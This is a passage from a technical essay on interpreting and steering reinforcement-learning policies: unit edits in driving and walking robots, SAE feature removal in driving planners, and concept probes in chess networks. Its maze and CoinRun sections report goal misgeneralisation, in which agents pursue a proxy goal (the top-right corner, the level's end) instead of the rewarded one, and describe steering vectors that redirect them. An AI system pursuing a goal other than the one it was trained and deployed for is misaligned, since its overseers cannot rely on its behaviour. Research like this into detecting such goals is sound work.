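| human throughout | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.57 |
| PPO policy alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | 0 |
| PPO, human steers during takeovers | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.58 |
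| PPO, human overwrites units | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| SAC policy alone | 0.75 | 5.75 | 0 |
| SAC, human steers during takeovers | 0.90 | 0.42 | 26.52 |
| SAC, human overwrites units | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.85 |

Most of the improvement comes from the person, who sees the cones and decides what to do about them. Direct steering raised the PPO policy's success by 0.17 without changing any units. Overwriting units added another 0.03, which is close to the spread between repeated tests. Overwriting units also led to fewer collisions than direct steering with PPO but more with SAC.

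The units mainly save effort. With PPO, human involvement fell to a twelfth because one key press starts a manoeuvre that the policy then carries out. However, this measure counts only the steps on which a person operates a control, and in both conditions the person also has to watch the road.

A key that triggered a scripted brake would save the same effort without interpretability research, and Li and colleagues did not compare their units with one. The unit may have the advantage of leaving the rest of the policy working. Li and colleagues report that the car stays in its lane while braking, as a factor specific to speed should allow, but they give no measurements of this.

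### Robots with legs

Li and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk forward over bumpy ground while sensing only its own body, then tested it among trees. Nobody can steer such a robot by setting its 12 joint torques by hand, so people turned and slowed it by overwriting units in its network. It covered a distance of 16.94 with this steering and 6.55 without it. A robot with a depth camera, trained in the test environment, covered 18.64, but with a spread of 6.45 between runs, so the steered robot and the camera robot can't be ranked.

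The participants did the seeing, and the experiment shows that they could use the units to carry out their decisions. An edit's effect also depends on the robot's posture. Stopping required a second unit, matched to pitch, because sharp braking could tip the robot over its front legs. Some participants found the robot harder to control than the car, and it could roll or flip if they braked while it was already pitching forward on a slope.

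Li and colleagues trained Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, only to move forward. By overwriting one to three units, people made it crouch, stand on tiptoe, jump and do a backflip, and they combined these skills to cross an obstacle course. The evidence is a video, with no count of attempts or falls. For the jump and the backflip, the researchers fixed in advance how long the edit lasted. The demonstrations show that the network can produce these movements when someone pushes its activations far enough, but not that it contains an unused backflip skill. A strong push to height, pitch and knee force could produce a flip even in a network that had learned nothing about flips.

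### Whether the matched unit is special

Li and colleagues conclude that their method finds causal relationships between units and movements, not only correlations. Overwriting a unit does change the movement, but most units in a small network influence the action somehow. The test should therefore be whether the matched unit controls its measurement better than other units would. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control that overwrites random or poorly matched units with the same care.

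There are reasons to expect that other units would sometimes work. Suppose unit $z_i$ is in the last hidden layer and feeds the action through weights $w_i$. Overwriting it changes the weighted sum behind the action by

$$w_i (v - z_i) = w_i v - w_i z_i.$$

If $z_i$ oscillates around zero, the edit adds a constant push $w_i v$ and removes the rhythmic term $w_i z_i$. The matching procedure used only the rhythm, but steering depends mostly on the constant push. Any unit with unequal weights to the left and right legs will tend to turn the robot if $v$ is large enough. The researchers usually chose $c$ by trying values until they saw the desired behaviour, which makes it easier to find a value that works for any unit.

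A shared rhythm is also weak evidence of a specific link between a unit and a measurement when the whole body repeats the same cycle. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) clustered the states that a policy visited while controlling a simulated two-legged cheetah and found a nearly periodic sequence of phases. In such a gait, many measurements and units will oscillate at the stride's frequency or a multiple of it.

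Li and colleagues also infer that the driving policy's speed unit gradually specialised during training, because the discrepancy between the unit and speed fell as the success rate rose. But they picked this unit because it had the smallest discrepancy at the end of training. Even if all 512 units drifted at random, the one that ended up closest to speed would probably have come closer over time.

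The best quantitative test of control used the ANYmal-C, another four-legged robot. A controller compared the robot's heading with a target and adjusted the matched unit to correct the error. The robot followed the target about as precisely as it did with the ordinary method, which gives the policy a turning command as an input, but it responded slightly more slowly. Li and colleagues set the command input to zero during this test, so the command could not have caused the turning.

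But they ran it on a policy already trained to follow such commands, so training had built a path from the command to the legs, and the matched unit may simply be part of that path. The result is weak evidence about policies that never learned to follow turning commands.

The correcting controller also hides differences between units. Let $e$ be the heading error and suppose the robot turns by $gv$ per step when the unit has value $v$. A controller that sets $v = Ke$ gives

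$$e(t+1) = (1 - gK)\, e(t).$$

With $K = 1$, a unit with $g = 0.5$ reduces an error of 10° to 0.3° in 5 steps, and a unit with $g = 0.1$ takes 33 steps to do the same. Precise tracking therefore requires only that the unit turn the robot in a consistent direction. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) later used the same kind of controller to control speed and height in robot policies built on language models.

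In the neuroscience experiments that inspired Policy Dissection, as Li and colleagues describe them, neuroscientists electrically stimulated different areas of the motor cortex in primates and recorded which movements followed, so every entry in the resulting map came from an intervention. Policy Dissection instead builds its map from passive recordings, then stimulates the units it has chosen. A network is far easier to stimulate than a brain, so a researcher could overwrite each of the 512 units at several strengths, measure the change in speed, and check where the matched unit ranks.

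### When the natural correlation has the wrong sign

The sign that Policy Dissection gets from phase has its own problem. A unit can follow speed because it helps set the speed or because it carries the speed reading from the policy's input. The driving policy observes its own speed, and the A1 observes its heading and turning rate. Such readings can persist deep into a network. *SleepWalking* (2026) fitted linear probes to the successive layers of walking policies for a humanoid and a Unitree Go1. In the Go1, the probes could still easily recover the body's sensor readings and the previous action from the second hidden layer.

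If a unit encodes measured speed, raising it will make a policy that tries to keep a steady speed slow down, just as heating a thermostat's sensor makes it turn down the heat. In ordinary runs, though, the unit rises and falls with speed, so Policy Dissection would assign it $\rho = 1$ and predict that raising it increases speed. Li and colleagues got the intended signs in their demonstrations, but they do not report how often the formula chose the wrong one.

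Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured this disagreement directly in a different kind of driving model. Their planner receives a front-camera image, the car's last four seconds of motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects the best-scoring one. They trained an SAE on the internal vector from which the planner computes the paths. For 270 of the SAE's features, they compared the feature's correlation with each output in ordinary scenes to the effect on that output of turning the feature up.

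| Planner output | Features with matching signs | Correlation between the two quantities |
|---|---|---|
| sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| curvature of the path | 40.3% | −0.29 |

If both signs were equally common, guessing would match about 50% of the time, so for a typical feature, ordinary driving barely predicts which way steering will push the car. The correlation of 0.69 suggests that features strongly associated with sideways displacement in ordinary driving are more predictable, and Policy Dissection selects units for a close match. But the feature that controlled braking best, increasing it in all 64 test scenes, belongs to a group that is active in fast driving on straight roads, where the car brakes less than average. If this feature represents high speed, the planner may respond to it by slowing down, as in the thermostat example.

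Gagvani and colleagues also steered all 340 features that ever activated and scored each on the size, steadiness, consistency and selectivity of its effect. The best braking feature scored 0.48, and 68 features scored above 0.1. This suggests that about a fifth of the features have some measurable control, so finding one that works is less impressive than finding one that outperforms the rest.

To link features to things on the road, they edited the camera images, such as by turning green traffic lights red, and then directly changed the features that had responded. Braking changed in the direction predicted by the image edit in 61% of cases, with a correlation of only 0.17. The route instruction could also be recovered from the features with 98.3% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the planner receives that instruction as an input. All of these tests examine only the planned path, which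 the car never drives, so they do not show whether the planner would undo the edit a moment later.

### Removing features from a driving model

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried to improve a driving model by removing features instead of adjusting them. The model, GTRS, scores a set of candidate paths with separate outputs for progress, collisions, lane keeping and so on. They inserted an SAE just before these outputs and estimated each feature's influence on each output. One feature had a negative influence on several scores. They set it and two closely correlated features to zero, then tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

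| Measure | SAE inserted, no edit | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited version also outperforms the original model without an SAE, which scored 0.524. But Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three features represent, so this is a useful repair, not the discovery of a named factor. The car became more cautious, trading progress for safety, and many other changes to an aggressive planner might have the same effect. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparison with three random features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) includes such a control for robot policies, comparing the effect of zeroing the selected features with that of zeroing randomly picked active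 ones.

The analysis also found that a feature for a car ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often stop in front of the agent at junctions, so the model seems to have learned to treat a car ahead as a sign of a red light. Editing this feature to change the following distance might also change how the model responds to red lights.

Similar edits work on models that only predict traffic. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studied three transformers that forecast where road users will go. Taş and Wagner subtracted the models' activations for slow vehicles from those for fast ones, and used the main component of the differences as a speed direction. Adding this direction during a forecast changed the predicted motion while keeping it physically feasible. Computing the direction with an SAE made the response closer to proportional to the size of the edit. A forecasting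 model doesn't act on its predictions, so these experiments avoid the feedback that makes edits to a driving policy hard to interpret.

### Walking controllers with labelled parts

Some recent locomotion research assigns meanings to parts of the network before training. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) bases a simulated rat's controller on the known biology of locomotion circuits, so the controller's units belong to known cell types. The trained rat walks at various speeds and changes gait naturally, without having imitated recordings of real rats. Removing particular cell types reproduced known changes in gait. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) similarly uses a connectome, a wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, to label a core of 3,609 recurrent units in a simulated humanoid's controller, and analyses the controller's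 pathways by intervening on them.

Biology gives researchers a standard that Policy Dissection lacks, because they know the expected effect of removing a cell type before they run the simulation. But the simulation matches biology partly because the designers wired the controller to resemble the animal. This standard also doesn't help with an ordinary trained network, whose units have no labels.

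*A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026) studied a humanoid robot with a spiking controller, in which units communicate by brief pulses. It found no obvious relationship between the network's activity and the rhythm of the robot's gait, yet silencing a random half of the network's groups of neurons ended the walking oscillations. The network was therefore necessary for walking, but because the silenced groups were chosen at random, the result doesn't show that any particular group controlled the gait.

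## A maze-solving agent: the channels that track its goal

An agent can control its speed and heading skilfully and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained several such agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of them steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, and researchers have since searched its network for the goal it pursues.

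### Cheese or corner

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has lost its abilities instead. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a rollout $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

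The left sum runs over goals $R$ that an agent might pursue competently, and the right sum runs over policies $d$ that need not pursue anything. The prior probability of each goal or policy is $\eta$. An agent misgeneralises if its reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small gridworld, rollouts that headed for the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for rollouts that got stuck after the starting position changed. The sums quickly become impractical to compute in larger environments, so the researchers judged agents there by watching what they did.

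Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right, and it generally ran past coins in other places. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much rarer. The agent's critic, which estimates value, and its actor, which chooses actions, had also learned different goals. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, but when the wall was made permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. A goal inferred from the critic may therefore not be the one that drives the agent's actions.

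The maze agent has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and moves one square or stays put. In all its training mazes, the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 region. Training rewarded finding the cheese within that region, because an agent that only went to the top-right corner would often have missed it. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

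Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected 5,239 rollouts in mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so that is the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not trained on. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these three distances was larger.

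Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close in the image, even if the path to it is long. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy only to 81.7%, compared with 75.9% when the distance from the cheese to the corner is left out. In 12 networks trained with other region sizes, the straight-line distance from the decision square had no weight in three and the opposite sign in one, while a greater distance from the cheese to the corner predicted that the agent was less likely to go to the cheese in all 12.

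### Eleven channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze, looked at the channels, and found 11 whose high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

Some channels should be expected to track the cheese, because it is visible in the input. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports linear probes on another network trained on the same kind of maze. Starting at the first convolutional layer, the probes almost perfectly distinguished mazes with cheese at one particular square from mazes with no cheese. Since the comparison mazes had no cheese, the probes may have detected the presence of cheese rather than its location.

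To test whether the agent uses the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues patched them (they call this resampling), replacing their activations with those from a different maze. They then checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the other maze's walls should not matter. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

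Two cheese locations often call for the same move, so the channels can matter even though the 40% is far from 100%. But the test counts any change of action, including moves away from the cheese's location in the other maze. The evidence about direction comes from pictures of individual mazes, in which the agent often moved towards that location. The 11% also shows that the channels carry something besides the location.

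Another experiment measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and included a control with 11 random channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| the 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed, which supports the hypothesis. But most of their effect, 0.88 out of 1.26, remained when the location was the same. Mini and colleagues call this result weaker than they expected and suggest that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the actions. The measure may also hide the effect of location, because most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the agent has little to decide. The procedure also drew a separate maze for each channel,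 so in the random condition the 11 channels could indicate 11 different locations.

### Sending the agent somewhere else

In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step. The activation's position in the 16×16 grid corresponds to a place in the maze, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze.

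To measure control over the whole maze, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and computed the normalised path probability

$$P(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves along the shortest path from the start to the target $s_t$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. It is not a success rate. On a path of 20 steps, a score of 0.95 means that the agent walks straight to the target 36% of the time, and a score of 0.7 means that it does so less than 0.1% of the time, though it may still arrive after some detours.

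On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit of +1.0 to all 11 channels. These averages include squares on the path to the top-right corner, which the agent tends to visit even without an edit. Control weakened with distance from that path, although a similar edit to seven of the channels raised the score at every distance.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese through mechanisms outside the 11 channels. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature accounted for only part of its buzzsaw avoidance.

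The gap could also come from the edit itself. Real cheese produces a pattern of values across neighbouring positions in each channel, and the edit replaces that pattern with one number at one position, on a grid coarser than the maze. Later layers might respond less to the single number even if the 11 channels were the only ones that mattered. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could run the same maze with cheese on the target square, record the 11 channels, and patch them into the run without cheese. Any remaining gap would come from the other 117 channels.

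### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer. Let $A(m, c, x)$ be the layer's activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and let $x_0$ be the starting square. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes at the start:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, x_0) - A(m, \varnothing, x_0)$$

The edit changes the activations to $A(m, c, x) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$ at every step of the rollout. With $\alpha = -1$, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes. As a control, the researchers added random numbers of similar size, which made the agent's moves incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect doesn't come just from disturbing the network.

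When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the vector leaves $A(m, \varnothing, x_0)$, exactly what the network computes when there is no cheese. The effect of the subtraction is less obvious once the mouse has moved. Turner, who supervised the project, writes that he doesn't understand why such edits work in a network with so many nonlinear steps.

Subtracting the cheese vector may work partly because each activation in a convolutional layer depends only on a patch of the image. If the patches that contain the cheese contain neither the mouse nor its starting square, their activations are the same as at the start, and the subtraction removes the cheese exactly. The patches are large (cheese in the middle of the image affects 100 of the 256 positions in each channel), so this holds only when the mouse and its starting square are both far from the cheese. Otherwise, the removal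 is approximate. This fits Mini and colleagues' finding that the agent behaved the same under the edit as with the cheese actually hidden in some mazes, but differently in others. They also found that a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

The top-right vector comes from changing the walls. Mini and colleagues opened a corridor in maze $m$ so that the mouse could reach a higher point in the top-right corner. If $m'$ is the changed maze, then

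$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m', c, x_0) - A(m, c, x_0).$$

(The formula in the paper's main text reverses the terms and omits the cheese from one of them, but the appendix and Turner's account both describe this version.) Adding the vector drew the agent to the corner in many mazes, including some where it had stopped short. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

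Each vector works either when added or when subtracted, but not both. Subtracting the cheese vector makes the agent ignore the cheese, but adding it does not make the agent seek cheese more often. Adding the top-right vector attracts the agent to the corner, but subtracting it does not keep the agent away from it.

Both results would follow if later layers respond to whether a feature is present, but not to how far its value goes outside the usual range. Let $s$ be 1 when the feature is in the image and 0 when it is not, and suppose later layers use only $\min(1, \max(0, s))$.

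| Feature | Used normally | Used after adding the vector | Used after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese, present in the image | 1 | 1 (from $s = 2$) | 0 |
| corridor to the corner, absent from the image | 0 | 1 | 0 (from $s = -1$) |

An edit can only remove the cheese, which is already there, or add the corridor, which is missing. The researchers considered a similar explanation for the cheese vector, that an agent which already sees the cheese gains nothing from seeing it more strongly. Turner leaves both asymmetries unexplained. The effect of $\alpha$ fits this explanation, at least in one maze. Adding half of the top-right vector had a minor effect, adding all of it had a strong one, and adding five times the vector changed little further. At 20 times the vector, the agent's moves made no sense.

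Researchers could also test this account. If it is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the agent to the missing cheese's location, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with an open corridor should make the agent less drawn to the corner.

Top-right vectors from small mazes led the agent competently to the middle of larger ones. A small maze fills only part of the image, and the rest is padding. If the maze sits near the centre, so does its top-right corner, and the vector would be sending the agent to that location in the image. A vector that represented the goal of reaching the top right should have led the agent there in a maze of any size.

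Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the networks trained with other region sizes. It worked for all of them except the one trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never seeks cheese elsewhere, and possibly the 2×2 network, which rarely does.

### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the network's "goal-motivation circuits". When the researchers first presented the result, a commenter objected that channel 55 may simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes its location but not how much the agent wants it, so we would expect a channel that encodes this belief to follow the cheese.

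The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target that moves with the cheese. By this definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be changes its motivation. Any motivation in a network must also consist of simple operations that do not look like wanting individually. This use of the word is consistent, but it does not distinguish the 11 channels from earlier layers that merely detect cheese.

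The difference matters for control. Suppose the agent goes to the cheese if

$$w\, g(\ell) > u,$$

where $\ell$ is the location it has registered for the cheese, $g(\ell)$ is how attractive cheese at that location is, $w$ is how strongly it weighs cheese, and $u$ is the pull of the corner. An edit to $\ell$ changes where the agent goes when it seeks cheese. An edit to $w$ changes how often it seeks cheese at all. The commenter argued that edits to beliefs would not give reliable control over a more capable agent, because its response to a false belief would depend on its plans. The researchers agreed, and said they were more interested in how training produces motivations than in steering agents this way.

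The existing evidence mostly favours the belief reading. When Mini and colleagues patched in the 11 channels from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent often ignored the new location and went to the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese that far away. The patch appears to have changed $\ell$, with the decision whether to go there made later. The project's first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the channels similarly, as inputs to goal-oriented circuits that work by "passing messages about where the cheese is".

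A cleaner test would need an agent that sometimes has a reason to avoid cheese. For example, the colour of the maze's border could indicate whether cheese brings a reward or a penalty. After training, a researcher would write the same false cheese location into the channels under both colours. If the agent approached that location under the reward colour and avoided it under the penalty colour, the channels would carry a location that later layers can use to approach or avoid the cheese. If the agent approached it under both colours, the channels would carry the attraction itself.

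### Why comparing two images may not reveal a preference

The cheese and top-right vectors both come from comparing two images. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show why this can fail to capture a preference. Their small agent can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. It has no memory, so its activations at the fork depend only on the current observation and are the same whichever route it then takes. Subtracting the fork activations for one route from those for the other therefore gives zero. Activations recorded later differ, but they reflect where the agent has ended up, not what made it choose that route.

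Their method uses gradients instead. It scores each recorded action by the reward $G$ that followed, under a new reward for the preferred route, and averages

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. (A further factor corrects for actions that came from a different policy.) Suppose the agent goes up with probability 0.43, and the scores for up and down are $w_{\text{up}}^\top h$ and $w_{\text{down}}^\top h$. The gradient is $0.57\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}})$ for going up and $-0.43\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}})$ for going down. With $G - b$ equal to 1 for up and −1 for down, one example of each gives an average of $0.5\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}})$, even though $h$ was identical in both.

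| Method | Takes the upper route when steered up | Takes the lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| difference of average activations | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| retraining the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The maze agent has no memory either, so comparing its activations on the same square requires changing the image. A gradient vector for choosing cheese at the decision square would be closer to an edit of $w$. But as with other steering, if it worked, it would control the preference without showing where the agent represents it.

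### Where the corner wins

In the last convolutional layer of Langosco and colleagues' maze network, researchers later found channels that correspond to directions of movement. They found these by comparing mazes that differ by a single wall, which determines whether the path to the cheese leads up or to the right. The activations of channel 121 summed to more than 35 in the mazes where the path led up, and to less than 11 in the others.

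The channels track the direction of the cheese mainly in mazes like those used in training, where the cheese was in the top-right region. When the mouse was on a decision square and channel 121's total activation was above 30, cheese in that region was almost always upwards, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually moved away from the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When it was strongly active and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, although the cheese was in that direction in only 33%.

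Setting channel 121 to zero tested whether it causes upward moves. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, this raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The result is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but weaker evidence that the misgeneralisation is located there. Upward moves seldom help when the cheese is at the bottom, so weakening any channel that favours them might have had the same effect. Comparisons with other upward channels, and with mazes that have the cheese at the top, would test this possibility.

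Halfway through the network, some channels indicate where the cheese is. By the last convolutional layer, the direction channels often point to the corner instead. The two sets of experiments suggest that the network weighs the cheese against the corner in the layers between, which neither study has explained.

The corner may have kept its influence because the agent learned to go there first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some support for this from other maze agents. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, most of them in two stages with different objects, and then let each agent choose between pairs of objects. Giving every object a score $q$ and setting

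$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, even though training had never required them to choose. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them.

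Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in a single stage, so it is still only a guess that the agent learned about the corner before the cheese. Examining copies of the network saved early in training could show which it learned first. Brown and Young's experiments also measure only behaviour, so they do not show whether an older goal survives as separate channels or as a bias in the layers that both goals share.

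## Chess networks: human concepts and future moves

Chess is a harder test of these methods than a maze. The strongest chess networks outplay most people, and over centuries chess theorists have named concepts that these networks may have learned.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design, each combine a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability $p(m)$ for every legal move $m$, along with a value that predicts the result of the game. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. It visits a move more often if the network gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with a high value, and the program normally plays the most-visited move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

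$$-\sum_m \pi(m)\log p(m),$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the share of visits that went to move $m$. AlphaZero's search ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games, so a move with 600 visits had a target of 0.75. The network learns to predict what the search will prefer without running it.

People wrote the search, so we know how it works, but we don't know what the network computes in a single pass. The network plays well even without search. A program that used only Leela's move probabilities reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network might do this by recognising patterns on the board, or training might have produced something like a search inside it.

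### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes for human chess concepts to every layer of the network at many points during training. Each concept was a function that computes a number from a position. Some came from the handwritten evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, such as those for king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so the researchers penalized the size of the probes' weights to limit overfitting.

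Every concept is a function of the position, which the network receives as input, so no layer can contain more information about a concept than the input does. A layer can only make that information easier to extract with a weighted sum. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their probes with probes on the raw input and with probes trained to predict random numbers. For numerical concepts, they reported the share of variation explained, $r^2$.

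Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000 of the million training steps. For Stockfish's overall score, $r^2$ was very low at first, exceeded 0.75 in the tenth layer by step 64,000, and levelled off at about step 128,000. A second training run gave similar results. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies. Probes for threats and for material imbalance did best at an early layer and much worse in later ones, so the later layers either discard this information or encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't extract. Several concepts about pawns were never readable.

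McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. The probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for a capture in progress, because its search continues until the exchange is over. The activations the probe was trained on apparently do account for it.

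The rise in accuracy over training is good evidence that AlphaZero learned to compute these quantities, or others closely correlated with them, but it is not evidence that AlphaZero uses them to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They also predicted the network's value output from the concepts, and found that piece counts mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. This analysis relates the output to properties of the position, but does not test which activations produce it.

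Changing one concept in a chess position without changing others is often impossible. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this, but McGrath and colleagues note the usual risk that later layers will receive inputs unlike those in training.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new ones by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point of a rejected line. They looked for a vector $v$ that solves

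$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t.$$

This is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. As written, $v = 0$ satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm, so a useful solution requires a margin, such as a difference of at least 1. Suppose $z_t^+ - z_t^-$ is $(2, -1)$ at one point and $(2, 1)$ at another. With a margin of 1, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$. It gives weight only to the first unit, which is higher in the chosen line at both points, and none to the second, whose difference changes sign. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece.

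Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, and compared each chosen line with several rejected ones. They then filtered the vectors in two ways, one of which was to keep only teachable concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. Earlier versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

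The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded activations on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and computed a set of basis vectors for each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basis reconstructed it better than the human one, no matter how many basis vectors they used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first filter, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both. The test may let through familiar ideas, because the vectors come from AlphaZero's own search and could fit AlphaZero's positions better for that reason alone.

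Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four matched its choices more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

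The result shows that the method can select positions from which experts learn something. It is less clear what they learned, since the four players could also have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's general style. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help separate these explanations, as the random training positions did for the earlier versions of the network.

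The human study also cannot show whether a concept vector affects AlphaZero's choices. The grandmasters saw positions and moves, and they could have learned just as much from a vector that correlates with a certain kind of plan without influencing it. In a separate test that bears on this question, Schut and colleagues amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero's activations and report that its moves then matched the concept more closely.

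### The square of a move not yet played

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used interventions to test whether Leela's network uses information about future moves to choose its current one. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's score only from the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store information about a future move in the vectors of the squares that move involves.

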